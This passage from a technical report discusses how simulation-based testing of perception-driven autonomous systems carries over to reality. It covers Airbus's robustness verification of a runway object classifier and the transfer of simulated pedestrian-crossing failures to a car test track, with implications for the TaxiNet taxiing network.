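Even with perfect labels, the recordings probably contain few of the large offsets and steep angles that the simulated tests started from, because professional pilots normally stay close to the line. Recorded video also does not change when the controller steers, so it can test individual estimates but not the closed loop.

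### A classifier tested on real runway images

Airbus has tested a network on real taxiing images, though for a different purpose. The network in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) classifies a small picture as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The pictures came from videos of aircraft in operation that Airbus collected on 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing.

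The network was correct on 1,145 of 1,342 real test images, or 85.3%. The researchers had already cropped each image and centred it on the object, whereas a complete system would first have to find the object in the scene. Airbus does not intend to use this version in its products and is developing more robust ones.

Elboher and colleagues then took the correctly classified images and tried to prove that small changes would not alter the answer. They considered three kinds of change:

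- With noise, every pixel can become lighter or darker independently, up to a limit.
- With brightness, all pixels shift by the same amount.
- With contrast, all pixels move towards or away from a fixed grey value in the same proportion.

A proof for a large change also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small change also counts for every larger one. Using these two rules saved computing time by settling about 59% of the noise and brightness questions without running the proof tool.

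The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since outdoor light is hard to predict while engineers can reduce some of the noise in a camera. However, the ranking follows partly from the definitions. A noise limit of 0.1 allows every pixel to be lightened by 0.1, among many other changes, so the network can never be more robust to noise than to a brightness shift of the same size. Only the size of the gap is informative. The proof also has to cover the most harmful pattern of noise, which a camera is unlikely to produce by chance.

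For TaxiNet, the study mainly shows that researchers can apply proof methods to real images if the network is small. The classifier received 32 by 32 grey pixels, or 1,024 numbers, about one two-hundredth of the input to the full-size version of TaxiNet. None of the three changes resembles a shadow, which darkens only part of an image. Mistaking a vehicle for a person is also a very different error from misplacing the centerline.

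### From simulated failures to a test track

The closest evidence on whether failures found with VerifAI and Scenic also happen in reality comes from tests on a car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to find dangerous situations, then recreated some of them at GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

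The researchers chose seven tests for the track, where a motorised platform moved a dummy across the road. They repeated each one several times:

| Result in the simulator | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe conditions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs predicted in simulation to be unsafe were unsafe, including one collision with the dummy, and 93.3% of those predicted to be safe were safe. The simulator was useful for choosing what to test, because unsafe cases were so rare in simulation that a team picking its track tests at random might have spent days without seeing one.

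The percentages are imprecise. Treating each run as independent gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 91% for 5 out of 8, and about 68% to nearly 100% for 14 out of 15. But the runs were not fully independent, because all eight in the first row repeat just two tests.

Individual runs could differ greatly from the simulation. In one test the simulated car kept at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, while the real one came within 1.94 m on its first run. In another, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 m over five runs on the track. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

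To measure the gap more fairly, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, using the timings recorded on the track. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units at the worst moment and by about 1 unit on average, where a unit is a metre of distance or a second of delay. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4 units on average. The researchers concluded that the simulator was good enough to find relevant tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

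These figures may not hold for an aircraft, in either direction. The car detected obstacles with lidar, which supplies its own light and is little affected by the time of day. TaxiNet depends on an ordinary camera, and its failures in simulation involved light, shadows and painted lines, which X-Plane has to draw convincingly. The causes of failure also differed. The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to poor planning, such as switching between yielding and overtaking, one to a wrong prediction and one to failing to see the pedestrian. In the TaxiNet study, every failure came from errors in the network's processing of the image.

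The team had also made the simulated track an unusually close copy of the real one, using hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans and photographs of the site. If X-Plane's version of a runway has cleaner paint or softer shadows than the real runway, failures that occur on one may not occur on the other.

Taxiing along an empty runway is simpler in other respects. There is no pedestrian whose timing has to match between the simulation and the real test, and a controller with good estimates steers back to the centerline after a small disturbance, so real and simulated paths might stay closer together than they did for the car.

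An equivalent test for TaxiNet would be easy to design. The simulator predicts when the shadow enters the image on a given runway and date, so a team could taxi the same stretch under a clear sky before and after that time, and again under clouds. A few dozen runs could reveal a failure as frequent as the original network's, but would be too few to distinguish a network that succeeds in 83% of runs from one that succeeds in 86%. At the track, eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, the 4,000 runs of the first TaxiNet experiment would take 160 half-days.
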